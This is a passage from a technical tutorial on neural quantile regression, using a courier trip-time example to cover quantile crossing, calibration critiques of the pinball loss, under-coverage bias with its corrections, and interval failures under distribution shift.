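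Learning every level can reduce accuracy at the two levels that form the interval. *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues, 2024) compared the designs on 12 datasets with a nominal level of 90%. Coverage was within 2.5 percentage points of the nominal level on all 12 datasets for the network with two fixed outputs, and on nine for the network that takes the level as an input. A network that learns every level also allows a search for the narrowest interval between two levels 90 percentage points apart, but these intervals had the right coverage on only five datasets. The search tends to pick intervals that look narrow because of estimation errors.

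Giving the network the quantile level as an input is more useful when the user needs the whole distribution. If the level is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the output is a random draw from the predicted distribution. *Implicit Quantile Networks For Emulation in Jet Physics* (2023) uses this method to simulate how a particle detector distorts measurements.

### Why quantiles cross

Suppose the firm's network outputs 12.10 minutes for the 80% quantile of a trip and 11.90 minutes for the 90% quantile. These cannot both be right, because if 90% of such trips take under 11.90 minutes, at least 90% take under 12.10. Statisticians call this quantile crossing. It happens because the pinball loss treats each level separately, so nothing in training forces the outputs into order.

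Quantiles at neighbouring levels cross most easily. In the running example, the true 80% and 81% quantiles are only 0.07 minutes apart. If each output had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 minutes, these two quantiles would cross 40% of the time, while the 10% and 90% quantiles, which are 5.13 minutes apart, would almost never cross. In a real network the outputs share layers, so their errors are similar and crossing is rarer. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz show in a simulated example that learning all levels jointly greatly reduces crossing, but joint learning alone does not rule it out.

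Fitted quantiles can cross outside the range of the source data even when their levels are far apart. Suppose a model is fitted to trips of 1 to 5 kilometres, and its 10% and 90% quantiles for a trip of d kilometres are 3 + 2d and 7 + 1.5d minutes. At 5 kilometres the interval is [13, 14.5], with the bounds in the right order. The two lines meet at 8 kilometres, and at 12 kilometres the 10% quantile is 27 minutes and the 90% quantile is 25.

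### Sorting the outputs

The simplest cure is to sort the outputs for each input. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, prove that the sorted curve is never further from the true one than the original, whichever method produced the estimates. An alternative called isotonisation replaces outputs that are out of order with their average. For the crossing above, the total errors are:

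| Method | 80% quantile | 90% quantile | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 11.68 | 12.56 | 0 |
| Raw outputs | 12.10 | 11.90 | 1.08 |
| Averaging | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.88 |
| Sorting | 11.90 | 12.10 | 0.68 |

Sorting the outputs can't increase their total error if error is measured by a convex function, such as the absolute value or the square. If the true quantiles are a ≤ b and the outputs for them are u and v, with u > v, the errors are u − a and v − b before sorting, and v − a and u − b after it. The two pairs have the same sum, but both errors after sorting lie between the two errors before it, so a convex measure never gives them a larger total. Isaev and colleagues rely on this inequality for the two ends of an interval. Swapping one disordered pair at a time extends the result to longer lists.

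If the levels are weighted equally, sorting also lowers the pinball loss, whatever the outcome. The reduction is the difference between the levels times the difference between the outputs, which here is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

Sorting can still make an individual quantile worse. If the 90% output is exactly right at 12.56 minutes and the 80% output is far too high at 13.50, sorting swaps them and makes the 90% quantile too high. Sorting also doesn't make a bad extrapolation credible. At 12 kilometres it gives the interval [25, 27], which is in order but no better supported than before. Chernozhukov and colleagues regard crossing that persists with unlimited data as a sign that the model is too simple, and recommend a more flexible one.

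### Networks that cannot cross

Another option is to build the order into the network. It can output the median and then, moving outwards, a positive distance from each level to the next. The softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), turns any real number z into a positive one. In the running example, a raw output of 2.48 on each side of the median becomes a distance of 2.56 minutes, which gives [7.44, 12.56]. With many levels, the distances need to be scaled down at the start of training. Raw outputs of zero give distances of 0.69, so 99 levels would initially span 68 standard deviations on a standardised outcome.

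If the level τ is an input, the network can be made monotone in it by using non-negative weights on every path from τ to the output, and activation functions that never decrease. The weights that act directly on x can have any sign. ReLU units are a poor choice because with non-negative weights they can only produce curves that bend upwards as τ rises, whereas the quantiles of a normal distribution bend downwards below the median. S-shaped activation functions, such as tanh, don't have this problem.

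A spline combines features of both designs. The network outputs the slopes of a few segments of a curve that gives the quantile as a function of τ, and positive slopes keep the curve increasing. One pass through the network then gives the quantile at every level, but the shape of the last segment determines the upper tail. If that segment is a straight line, the predicted distribution has a finite upper limit.

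For a single wide interval, sorting the two outputs is enough, because they rarely cross on inputs similar to the training data. Building the order into the network is more useful for fine grids of quantile levels and for sampling. It guarantees only that the quantiles are in order, so their values can still be wrong.

### Why extreme levels are hard

Of 1,000 trips, about 100 lie above the true 90% quantile but only about 10 above the 99% quantile. The other 990 contribute very little to the 99% estimate, because the pinball gradient is the same however far below the prediction they lie. If the firm uses the tenth-longest trip as its estimate of the 99% quantile, the true share of trips longer than that is between 0.5% and 1.7% with 95% probability.

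In the running example, the standard error of a quantile estimated from 1,000 trips is 0.08 minutes at the median, 0.11 at the 90% level and 0.24 at the 99% level. With a longer tail, such as a trip time of 8 minutes plus an exponential delay with a mean of 2 minutes, the standard error at the 99% level rises to 0.63 minutes. These figures are for 1,000 trips of one kind. If the network has to distinguish ten kinds of trip, there is only about one trip above the 99% level for each kind.

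Drawing the levels uniformly also leaves the network with few training examples at extreme levels. Only one draw in 100 is above 0.99, and few outcomes lie above such a quantile. With 1,000 training points and one level drawn per point in each pass through the data, a level above 0.99 is paired with an outcome above its quantile about once in 20 passes. Drawing extreme levels more often makes these pairs more common, but it doesn't add any long trips to the data. Beyond the 99.9% level, 1,000 points contain about one relevant outcome or none, so the firm would have to assume a shape for the tail.

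### The case against the plain pinball loss

The pinball loss rewards both correct coverage and narrow intervals, but the user can't choose how much weight each gets. Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond Pinball Loss* that with flexible networks, the loss favours narrowness over coverage. They prove that for any predictions with perfect average calibration on a finite dataset, there are other predictions with a lower pinball loss but worse calibration.

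The proof changes a single prediction. Suppose 100 trips each have a predicted 90% quantile of 12.56 minutes, and exactly 10 take longer, including one of 14 minutes. Raising the prediction for that trip alone to 14.1 minutes cuts its loss from 1.30 to 0.01, but now 91 trips are below their predicted quantiles instead of 90. A similar change could lower almost any loss that adds up over data points while making coverage worse, so the result is about overfitting.

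Their simulation is stronger evidence. As training went on, the pinball loss on test data kept falling while calibration got worse. When validation loss was lowest, the intervals were too narrow for the noise in the data. Penalising large weights or using dropout did not reliably help, and calibration got worse on five of eight real datasets. Chung and colleagues offer a plausible reason. When the level is an input, a penalty that smooths the network also makes its output change less with the level, which pushes the quantiles together.

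Their main replacement has two terms, one for calibration and one for width. If fewer than 90% of outcomes lie below the predicted 90% quantile, the calibration term is the sum of the distances from the quantile to the outcomes above it, divided by the total number of outcomes. If more than 90% lie below, the term uses the outcomes below the quantile instead, and at exactly 90% it is zero. The width term penalises width only when coverage is above the nominal level. A weight λ, which they choose by cross-validation, balances the two terms.

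They also tried two other methods. One trains on the interval score for randomly drawn nominal levels. The other estimates quantiles from groups of similar training points and then fits a network to these estimates. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each quantile level and the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile. The fusion data cover ten tasks about plasma in a nuclear fusion reactor, each with 468 inputs and 100,000 training points.

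| Training method | Eight standard datasets | Ten fusion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss, random levels | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Calibration and width terms | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Interval score, random levels | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Estimates from similar points | 3.8 | not tested |

Training with the pinball loss clearly gave the worst results on this measure. However, the pinball loss is a proper score, and the network with separate terms scored worse on it in all 18 tasks, by 2% to 14% on the fusion tasks. Its better average calibration therefore came with less accurate quantiles overall. The method that uses similar points is a stronger alternative, since it had the lowest pinball loss on seven of the eight standard datasets, but finding similar points is impractical with 468 inputs.

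The interval score differs from the pinball loss only by the factor 2/α, so training on it reweights the quantile levels. A 98% interval gets ten times the weight of an 80% interval. Networks trained on the interval score were better calibrated, which suggests that weighting the levels equally was part of the problem. Calibration under the ordinary pinball loss also improved on seven of eight datasets when Chung and colleagues grouped points with similar values of one input into the same minibatch.

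### Learning an interval without fixing its levels

Pouplin and colleagues object that the levels 0.1 and 0.9 are arbitrary. If trip times are 8 minutes plus the exponential delay, these levels give the interval [8.21, 12.61], which is 4.39 minutes wide. The interval [8, 11.22] also covers 80% of trips and is 27% narrower.

Their method, relaxed quantile regression, learns two bounds μ₁ and μ₂ directly. With c for the desired coverage and κ = (y − μ₁)(y − μ₂), which is negative exactly when the outcome lies between the bounds, the loss is

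$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} c\,\kappa & \text{if } \kappa \ge 0 \\ (c - 1)\,\kappa & \text{if } \kappa < 0 \end{cases}$$

If we subtract the derivative of the expected loss with respect to μ₂ from the derivative with respect to μ₁, we get (μ₂ − μ₁)(c − P(μ₁ < Y < μ₂)). This difference must be zero at the minimum, so the coverage is c. Swapping the two bounds doesn't change the loss, so the user takes the smaller one as the lower bound, and the bounds cannot cross.

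The same derivatives imply that the mean of the outcomes inside the interval must equal the overall mean, which determines where the interval lies. For the exponential delays this gives [8.33, 14.16], which is a third wider than the ordinary quantile interval. Pouplin and colleagues therefore add a penalty of λ(μ₂ − μ₁)²/2 and raise the target coverage by 2λ to compensate. In their simulation with skewed noise and 80% intervals, the average width was 1.61 for ordinary quantile regression, 1.72 for the new loss alone and 1.50 with the penalty, all at about the right coverage. With symmetric noise there was no difference.

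On the 12 real datasets the gain was small. The new penalised method and ordinary quantile regression both reached the desired coverage on all 12. The new method's coverage differed from 90% by an average of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for ordinary quantile regression. Its intervals were the narrowest or joint narrowest on nine datasets, and those of ordinary quantile regression were on eight. The benefit was clearer when the width penalty was replaced with a penalty on the correlation between an interval's width and whether it misses the true value. That correlation was then weaker for the new method than for ordinary quantile regression with the same penalty on eight of nine datasets, which suggests better conditional coverage.

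The new loss is also less robust than the pinball loss. Its gradient grows with an outcome's distance from the bounds, so a delivery that a driver forgot to log can move the interval a long way. The user also doesn't know how many of the misses fall on each side of the interval. For example, all of the 20% of trips outside the interval [8, 11.22] are late. A firm that promises delivery times should therefore keep the fixed levels. A network with fixed levels is also easier to train, because it needs only the ordinary pinball loss and has no penalty weight to tune.

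## Why intervals are often too narrow on data from the same source

Training adjusts a network's output bias until about 90% of the training outcomes lie below its predicted 90% quantiles. The share is usually lower for new outcomes from the same source.

Unlike the failures on new datasets, this one is caused by overfitting. In the studies below, training and test points come from the same distribution, so they are exchangeable. The shortfall in coverage can be measured on a random part of the source data kept out of training. Suppose the courier firm's 80% intervals cover 72% of these held-out trips and 60% of trips in a second city. Coverage in the second city is then 20 percentage points too low, but 8 of those points were already missing on the source data, and the move added the other 12.

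### A formula for linear models

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, prove that quantile regression undercovers even when the model has exactly the right form. In their setting the outcome is a linear function of d inputs plus noise:

$$y = w_*^\top x + z$$

The inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the noise z doesn't depend on them. The true quantile at level α is then also linear in x. They fit a linear quantile to n training points by minimising the pinball loss without regularisation, and let n and d grow together so that d/n approaches a small constant κ. For α above 0.5, the coverage approaches

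$$\alpha - \left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\kappa$$

plus terms that are much smaller when κ is small. With α = 0.9 and ten training points per input, κ is 0.1 and the coverage is about 0.86. Classical theory misses this effect because it keeps d fixed while n grows, which makes κ vanish.

Fitted lower quantiles come out too high, just as upper ones come out too low, so an interval misses too many outcomes at both ends. If the firm fits the 10% and 90% quantiles to 1,000 trips with 100 inputs, about 14% of new trips fall below the lower bound and 14% above the upper one, so its 80% interval covers only about 72%. In general, the coverage of such an interval is roughly its nominal level times 1 − d/n, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples.

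*Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) reports simulations of the same setting with 300 training points and a 90% quantile. With one input, about 10% of new outcomes were above the estimated quantile, as intended. The share was visibly higher with 15 or 30 inputs, and it was more than 20% with 90 inputs. The formula gives 12%, 14% and 22% for 15, 30 and 90 inputs.

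### Why errors in the coefficients lower coverage

Errors in the fitted coefficients make the predicted quantile too high for some inputs and too low for others. Even when these errors average out to zero, they can reduce overall coverage. Suppose the correct 90% quantile for the firm is 12.56 minutes for every trip, but the predicted quantile is one minute too low for half of the trips and one minute too high for the other half. The low value covers 78.3% of its trips and the high value covers 96.3%, so overall coverage is 87.3%. Lowering the quantile reduces coverage by 11.7 percentage points, while raising it adds only 6.3, because trip times become rarer further into the tail.

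For small errors, the change in coverage is approximately

$$\phi\, m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi'\, s^2$$

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the prediction's error across inputs, φ is the density of the noise at the quantile, and φ′ is the slope of that density. Errors in the coefficients contribute to s². In the upper tail of a distribution with a single peak, φ′ is negative, so these errors always lower coverage. Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for levels above 75%, assuming symmetric inputs, symmetric single-peaked noise and small errors. The shortfall is then at least proportional to the squared error of the coefficients, which is typically of the order of d/n.

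An error in the intercept contributes to m and can change coverage in either direction. With normal noise, it lowers coverage, as errors in the coefficients do. Of the four percentage points lost in the example with κ = 0.1, the coefficients account for about 3.3 and the intercept for 0.7. If the noise has two peaks, the density may be rising at the quantile. Errors in the coefficients then raise coverage, but the error in the intercept lowers it by more. The total shortfall doesn't depend on the shape of the noise because the terms with φ′ cancel in the sum.

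A model with more parameters than training points can pass through every training outcome. For linear models with many more inputs than points and symmetric noise, Bai and colleagues prove that gradient descent from zero reaches such a fit and that its coverage is close to 50% at every nominal level. An exact fit has zero pinball loss for every α, so the fit doesn't depend on α. Its errors on new inputs are symmetric around zero, which makes a new outcome about as likely to lie above the prediction as below it.

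### Networks on real data

The same study trained networks with two hidden layers to predict the 90% quantile on six datasets. Training ran for a fixed 1,500 passes through the data. The table shows the average test coverage over eight random splits. In the last column, the hidden layers had 512 units and only the output layer was trained.

| Dataset | Inputs | Training points | Linear model | 64 units per layer | 512 units per layer | 512 units, output layer only |
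|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| Bike rentals | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| STAR (school achievement) | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Medical spending, panel 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% | 89.6% |
| Medical spending, panel 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |

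The fully trained networks covered too few outcomes on every dataset, and the wide ones did worse than the narrow ones. The pattern was similar at other levels; on the crime data, for example, the wide network's 80% quantile covered 56% of outcomes and its 95% quantile covered 74%. These figures are for a single bound, and an interval has two. If a 10% quantile were as far off as the 90% quantile on the crime data, the 80% interval between them would cover only about 26% of outcomes.

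### How far the formula carries over

The linear theory predicts the direction of the error on real data but not its size. Bai and colleagues also fitted linear models to smaller and smaller subsets of one of the medical datasets. Coverage fell to 88.7% at d/n = 0.1, 87.2% at 0.2 and 84.8% at 0.5, whereas the formula gives 86%, 82% and 70%. They read this as evidence that the theory may hold broadly. The trend supports that reading, but coverage fell short of its target by only about a third of the predicted amount or less. Nonlinearity does not explain the difference, since coverage was nearly the same when they replaced the outcomes with simulated ones from a linear model. Incomplete training is a more likely reason, because coverage agreed very well with the theory in their simulations with normally distributed inputs, where they ran gradient descent until the loss had practically stopped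 changing.

It isn't clear what d should be for a network. The wide network on the crime data has about 315,000 parameters for 1,599 training points, far outside the range of the formula, yet it covered 63% rather than 50%. With only the output layer trained, the network is a linear model with 512 fixed features. The formula then gives 77%, but actual coverage was 88%. Counting parameters therefore overstates the problem, and measuring coverage on held-out data is a better way to find the size of the shortfall.

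### Adjusting the level

If the coverage at level α is predictably too low, one can train at a higher level α′. Setting the coverage from the formula equal to the target gives

$$\alpha' - \left(\alpha' - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\kappa = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha' = \frac{\alpha - \kappa/2}{1 - \kappa}$$

For α = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, the adjusted level is 0.85/0.9 = 0.944. Gibbs and colleagues print 1 − κ/2 in the denominator, but this must be a slip because it gives 0.895, which is below the target. The correction is approximate because the formula leaves out smaller terms. For normal noise, the exact equations behind the theorem give about 89% coverage at the adjusted level.

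Gibbs and colleagues avoid the formula and its assumptions by using leave-one-out coverage to choose the level. Leave-one-out coverage is the fraction of training points whose outcomes lie below the quantile predicted by a model fitted to all the other points. Computing it directly takes n fits for each candidate level, but they show that a single fit is enough.

Their method uses the dual variables of the fit, one for each training point. At level τ, the dual variable is τ if the outcome lies above the fitted quantile and −(1 − τ) if it lies below. A linear fit with d inputs and an intercept normally passes exactly through d + 1 outcomes, and their dual variables can lie anywhere between those two values. All the dual variables sum to zero. If a point's dual variable is positive, a fit without that point would pass below its outcome and fail to cover it. If the dual variable is negative,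 the fit would cover the outcome. The leave-one-out coverage is therefore the share of points whose dual variables are not positive.

A 90% quantile fitted to 1,000 trips with 100 inputs has about 850 trips below it, 50 above it and 100 on it. The dual variables of the 100 trips on the fit are spread roughly evenly between −0.1 and 0.9, so they sum to about 40, which balances −85 from the trips below and 45 from the trips above. About ten of the 100 are negative. Adding these to the 850 trips below gives a leave-one-out coverage of about 860 out of 1,000, or 86%, as in the formula, although 950 of the training trips lie on or below the fit.

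The proof requires a convex problem, a continuous outcome and a small technical change, such as adding a little noise to the inputs. The method worked on real data without this change. Gibbs and colleagues also prove that the estimate converges to the true coverage in the linear setting with normal inputs when d/n is below 2/π (about 0.64).

Changing the quantile level is not always enough. In simulations with a 90% target, it restored coverage when d/n, the ratio of inputs to training points, was at most 0.1, but at higher ratios coverage was too low at every level. As the level approaches 1, the fit rises until it lies on or above all training outcomes, but it still touches d + 1 of them. Nearly all of these would fall above the fit if they were left out of training, so coverage cannot rise much above 1 − d/n. For normal noise, the ceiling is about 91% at d/n = 0.1 and 83% at 0.2. A 99%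 quantile reaches this limit even with about 100 training points per input.

The solution is to add a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients and shrinks them. For each penalty weight, Gibbs and colleagues find the level with the best leave-one-out coverage. Among the weights that reach the target, they choose the one that makes misses least correlated with any input. Increasing only the penalty and keeping the level at 0.9 can also restore coverage, but the penalty usually has to be so strong that the coefficients become less accurate.

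### Two other corrections for linear models

A second method fixes the intercept at a constant c, fits the coefficients around it, and chooses c by leave-one-out coverage. This also fails by itself when there are many inputs (d/n of 0.3 or more). The search almost always ended at the largest c allowed and coverage was still too low, so the final version again includes a ridge penalty. Conformalized quantile regression (Romano et al.) also adds a constant, but after training and using held-out data.

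The third method adds the new point to the training data with a guessed outcome and refits the model. The upper bound is the largest guess for which the new point's dual variable stays below a threshold. An earlier version, also by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, drew the threshold at random. This guaranteed exact coverage, but with 40 inputs and 200 training points, the average bound varied by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the draw. The new version uses a fixed threshold, the τ-quantile of the dual variables from the original fit. It still needs much more computation per prediction than the first two methods, which need only as much as ordinary quantile regression.

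Gibbs and colleagues compared the methods' 90% intervals on data about crime rates (up to 99 inputs, 400 training points) and how often readers shared news articles (up to 55 inputs, 200 training points). Ordinary quantile regression undercovered more as they added inputs, while all three corrections had about the right coverage. Adjusting the level or the intercept gave the shortest intervals. The random threshold gave intervals up to twice as long as adjusting the level did. With either kind of threshold, misses were less correlated with the inputs, a sign of better conditional coverage. For a linear model, adjusting the level together with a ridge penalty seems the best default, and the fixed threshold is worth its drawbacks when coverage has to be right in particular subgroups.

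### What helps a network

The leave-one-out shortcut does not apply to a whole network, because training a network isn't a convex problem. It could be applied to the output layer alone, but the hidden layers were trained on every training point, so the result would probably be too optimistic. Networks therefore need other precautions and a check on held-out data.

The usual precautions are early stopping and regularisation. For example, *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) trains quantile networks with dropout and a small weight penalty, and chooses the number of passes through the data by cross-validation. But stopping at the lowest validation loss can still leave the intervals too narrow, as it did in the simulation by Chung and colleagues.

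Experiments by Dewolf and colleagues suggest that these precautions help but aren't reliable. They used small networks with 64 hidden units, dropout, a weight penalty and at most 100 passes through the data. Their 90% intervals covered 86% of outcomes on the crime data and 84% on STAR. Bai and colleagues trained networks of similar size for 1,500 passes, and those missed 24% and 17% of outcomes on one side alone. The comparison isn't a clean test of early stopping, because Dewolf and colleagues decided when to stop training from the coverage and width of the intervals instead of the loss. Across their ten datasets, coverage ranged from 81% on one with 135 rows to 99.7% on one with 11,934. Dropout may explain some of the overcoverage. It adds noise to the predictions during training, so the network learns wider intervals than it needs when dropout is off.

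More training data reduces the problem. According to the linear formula, the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, so with 100 inputs, a 90% quantile loses four percentage points of coverage with 1,000 examples and one with 4,000. Dewolf and colleagues found that training on all the available data generally gave better coverage and width than training on half of it. But a large network can still overfit a large dataset, as the wide network did on the medical data with more than 12,000 examples.

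One can also adjust the level for a network that takes τ as an input. If only 86% of held-out outcomes lie below its output at τ = 0.9, one can raise τ until 90% do, without retraining. The outcomes must be held out, because errors on the training data are too small. When Dewolf and colleagues corrected intervals using the training data itself, coverage fell sharply for some models. Adjusting τ does little if the network has nearly interpolated its training data, because its outputs at different levels then almost coincide. In that case, the network has to be retrained with stronger regularisation or fewer passes over the data.

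## How the intervals fail on a different dataset

Suppose the courier firm's 80% intervals cover 80% of held-out trips in its own city but only 60% of trips in a second city. Either trip times in the second city have a different distribution, or the network's bounds are less accurate for the kinds of trip that are common there.

### When the outcomes move or spread out

Take trips for which the network gives the interval [7.44, 12.56], and suppose their times in the second city are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The coverage is

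$$\Phi\left(\frac{12.56 - \mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{7.44 - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.

| Trip times in the second city | Below the interval | Inside | Above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 10, standard deviation 2 (no change) | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 3 | 20% | 61% | 20% |
| Mean 12, standard deviation 2 | 1% | 60% | 39% |
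| Mean 12, standard deviation 3 | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 1 | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |

A larger spread and a higher mean reduce coverage by about the same amount here, but the larger spread adds misses at both ends, whereas the higher mean puts 39% of trips above the upper bound. They also call for different corrections. If the mean has moved to 12 minutes, widening the interval to 10 ± 3.70 minutes would restore 80% coverage, but so would moving the original interval up by two minutes, without making it wider.

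The same shift reduces coverage more when the outcome is less noisy. With a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes, the correct source interval is [9.36, 10.64]. If the mean moves to 12, coverage falls below 1%. Intervals for nearly deterministic outcomes, such as the results of a physical simulation, can lose almost all their coverage from an error that would matter much less for noisier outcomes.

A change in spread can also raise coverage. If the firm trains its network in the noisier city, the interval is [6.16, 13.84], which covers 95% of trips in the quieter one. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) found the same asymmetry in intervals that predict when an event happens in a video. Calibrating on one collection of videos and testing on another lowered coverage by 4.8 to 18.9 percentage points, and swapping the two collections raised it by 6.5 to 18.8 points.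 In *Development and validation of predictive models for the hemodialysis adequacy index (Kt/V)*, 80% intervals from boosted trees covered 87% of outcomes in the internal validation data and 93% in an external dataset, although they were slightly narrower there. The external outcomes were probably easier to predict. Overcoverage on one new dataset is weak evidence that a model's intervals will cover enough outcomes on the next.

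### When rare inputs become common

Covariate shift lowers a quantile network's coverage only through errors in the fitted quantiles, and these errors tend to be largest where the network had little training data. Suppose only 50 in every 1,000 of the firm's source trips are longer than 4 kilometres. About five of those 50 lie above the true 90% quantile. Errors on long trips add little to the average pinball loss, so training does little to correct them.

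Suppose the network covers 81% of the shorter trips but only 61% of the long ones. In the source data, where 5% of trips are long, its coverage is 0.95 × 81% + 0.05 × 61% = 80%, as intended. In a second city where 60% of trips are long, coverage is 0.4 × 81% + 0.6 × 61% = 69%. Long trips take no more time in the second city, so coverage falls only because they are more common. The firm could have found the problem in the source data by computing coverage separately for long trips. Long trips are 12 times as common in the second city, so under the bound by Isaev and colleagues, the root-mean-square error of the fitted quantiles can grow by a factor of up to √12, or about 3.5.

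Covariate shift lowers coverage only if the target data are concentrated where the bounds are worse. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a predictor whose absolute error is one at every input. An interval with a half-width of one around the prediction always covers the outcome, however far the inputs move.

### Units, scaling and missing inputs

Some intervals fail only because two organisations record the same quantities differently. If the second city records trip times in seconds, every outcome is far above the interval and somebody will notice at once. Wrong units in an input are more dangerous because the output still looks plausible. Suppose trip times average 2.5 minutes plus 1.5 minutes per kilometre, and the second city records distances in miles. A trip of 5 kilometres appears as 3.1, so the network gives the interval for 3.1 kilometres, [4.59,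 9.71], instead of [7.44, 12.56]. That interval covers 44% of 5-kilometre trips, nearly all the others take longer than its upper bound, and the error grows with distance.

Standardisation can cause the same problem. Suppose trips in the source data average 3 kilometres and trips in the second city average 6. If the firm standardises the new distances with their own mean, a 6-kilometre trip becomes zero, which meant 3 kilometres during training. With the same times per kilometre and a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the resulting interval covers 17% of these trips. The firm should store the constants from the source data with the network and use them to standardise new inputs.

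An input may also be missing from the new dataset. In the earlier example, trip times have a standard deviation of 1 minute in quiet hours and 3 minutes in the rush hour. Suppose the second city doesn't record the hour, and the software fills in a default that means "quiet". Every trip then gets the interval [8.72, 11.28], which covers 80% of quiet trips but only 33% of rush-hour trips. If the two kinds of trip are equally common, total coverage is 57%. With "rush hour" as the default, total coverage would be 90%, but the intervals for quiet trips would be three times too wide.

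A variable that neither dataset contains is harder to notice. Suppose a trip takes 9 minutes on average to a building with a lift and 13 to one without, each with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The firm doesn't record whether buildings have lifts. In its own city, 25% of the buildings have none, so the overall mean is 10 minutes, the standard deviation is 2, and the 10% and 90% quantiles are 7.89 and 13.25. In the second city, 75% of the buildings have no lift, and the interval between those quantiles covers only 67% of trips, with 30% above it and 3% below. A missing lift adds the same 4 minutes on average in both cities, but the firm sees a conditional shift because the distribution of trip times for the same recorded inputs has changed.

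Gaps in the source records can have a similar effect. *Transfer Learning with Conformalized Quantile Regression for Solar PV Forecasting* (2026) studied solar panels in a place where power cuts interrupt the data. The intervals of a model trained from scratch were adjusted on a held-out calibration set to cover 90% of outcomes, but they covered only 84% in a clean test set. The study attributes the shortfall to missing data in the calibration set, which left the intervals miscalibrated for clean afternoon observations.

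### Beyond the range of the source data

Most networks for tabular data use ReLU units, whose behaviour outside the source data is easy to work out. With a single input d and one hidden layer, a predicted quantile is

$$q(d) = b + \sum_j a_j \max(w_j d + c_j,\ 0)$$

Each unit has a kink at d = −c_j/w_j, where it switches between zero and a straight line. Beyond the last kink, q(d) is a straight line. Deeper networks with more inputs also consist of finitely many linear pieces, so any straight path eventually stays in one of them. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent approaches a linear function along any direction from the origin. In its experiments, the predictions became linear almost immediately outside the training range.

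For the firm, both bounds become straight lines beyond 5 kilometres. If each rises by 1.5 minutes per kilometre from [7.44, 12.56], the interval at 12 kilometres is [17.94, 23.06]. The source data don't show which of the following holds at that distance:

| At 12 kilometres | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The mean keeps rising by 1.5 minutes per kilometre and the standard deviation stays at 2 | 80% |
| The true slope is 1.8 minutes per kilometre | 58% |
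| The standard deviation grows in proportion to distance, to 4.8 minutes | 41% |
| Long trips cross a river, which adds 5 minutes | 11% |

The interval is equally wide in all four cases, because nothing in the pinball loss makes the two lines move apart where there are no training points. They can also converge and cross. Smooth activation functions don't reliably help. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that it diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit approaches a line on one side and zero on the other.

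Networks with images or text as inputs may behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as such inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant close to the best prediction one could make without the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the biases determined more of the output. For the pinball loss, the best constants are the quantiles of all source outcomes pooled, which would usually give a wide and fairly cautious interval. Kang and colleagues did not test the pinball loss, but the variance their Gaussian networks predicted did rise with the shift. They also found exceptions, such as images altered deliberately to mislead the network.

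### Quantile networks on images from new places

Direct tests of quantile networks on images are less encouraging. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, trained a standard image network with the pinball loss and adjusted its 90% intervals to cover exactly 90% of the validation data. Coverage on test data was about 90.5% on two synthetic datasets without a shift, but below 90% on each of six real datasets.

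| Predicted quantity | Target data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour size in brain scans | Other scans from the same collection | 88% |
| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | Other African countries | 82% |
| Building area in aerial images | Rural Austria instead of two American cities | 76% |
| Size of skin lesions | Australia instead of Austria | 72% |
| Heart volume in ultrasound images | After filling instead of after contraction | 71% |
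| Area of cell nuclei in tissue images | A different hospital or institution | 68% |

These networks may have moved towards the pooled quantiles, but not enough to keep coverage at 90%. Two synthetic tests show where the misses can lie. In one, the network counted cells in images. The training images contained between 50 and 150 cells, the test images contained between 1 and 200, and coverage was 52%. If the counts are spread evenly, about half of the test images fall within the training range, so covering 90% of those and none of the others would give 45%. In the other test, the network estimated the angle of a chair, and the training range made up two thirds of the test range. Coverage was 66%, where the same calculation gives 60%. The intervals probably worked almost normally inside the training range and missed most outcomes outside it.

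The random start of training also matters more on new data. Between training runs, the coverage of the building intervals had a standard deviation of nine percentage points, compared with less than one on the data without a shift. All these networks had the right coverage on the validation data, so a user could not choose between the runs based on validation coverage.

Learned widths can fail to transfer to a new dataset, but replacing them with constant widths doesn't always help. A quantile network has to learn how uncertain each case is, and it may learn this wrongly. On the tissue images, intervals of constant width around an ordinary network's prediction covered 84%, against 68% for the quantile network. But on the heart and building images, the constant-width intervals did worse, covering 60% and 64%.

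### An engineering benchmark with three grades of shift

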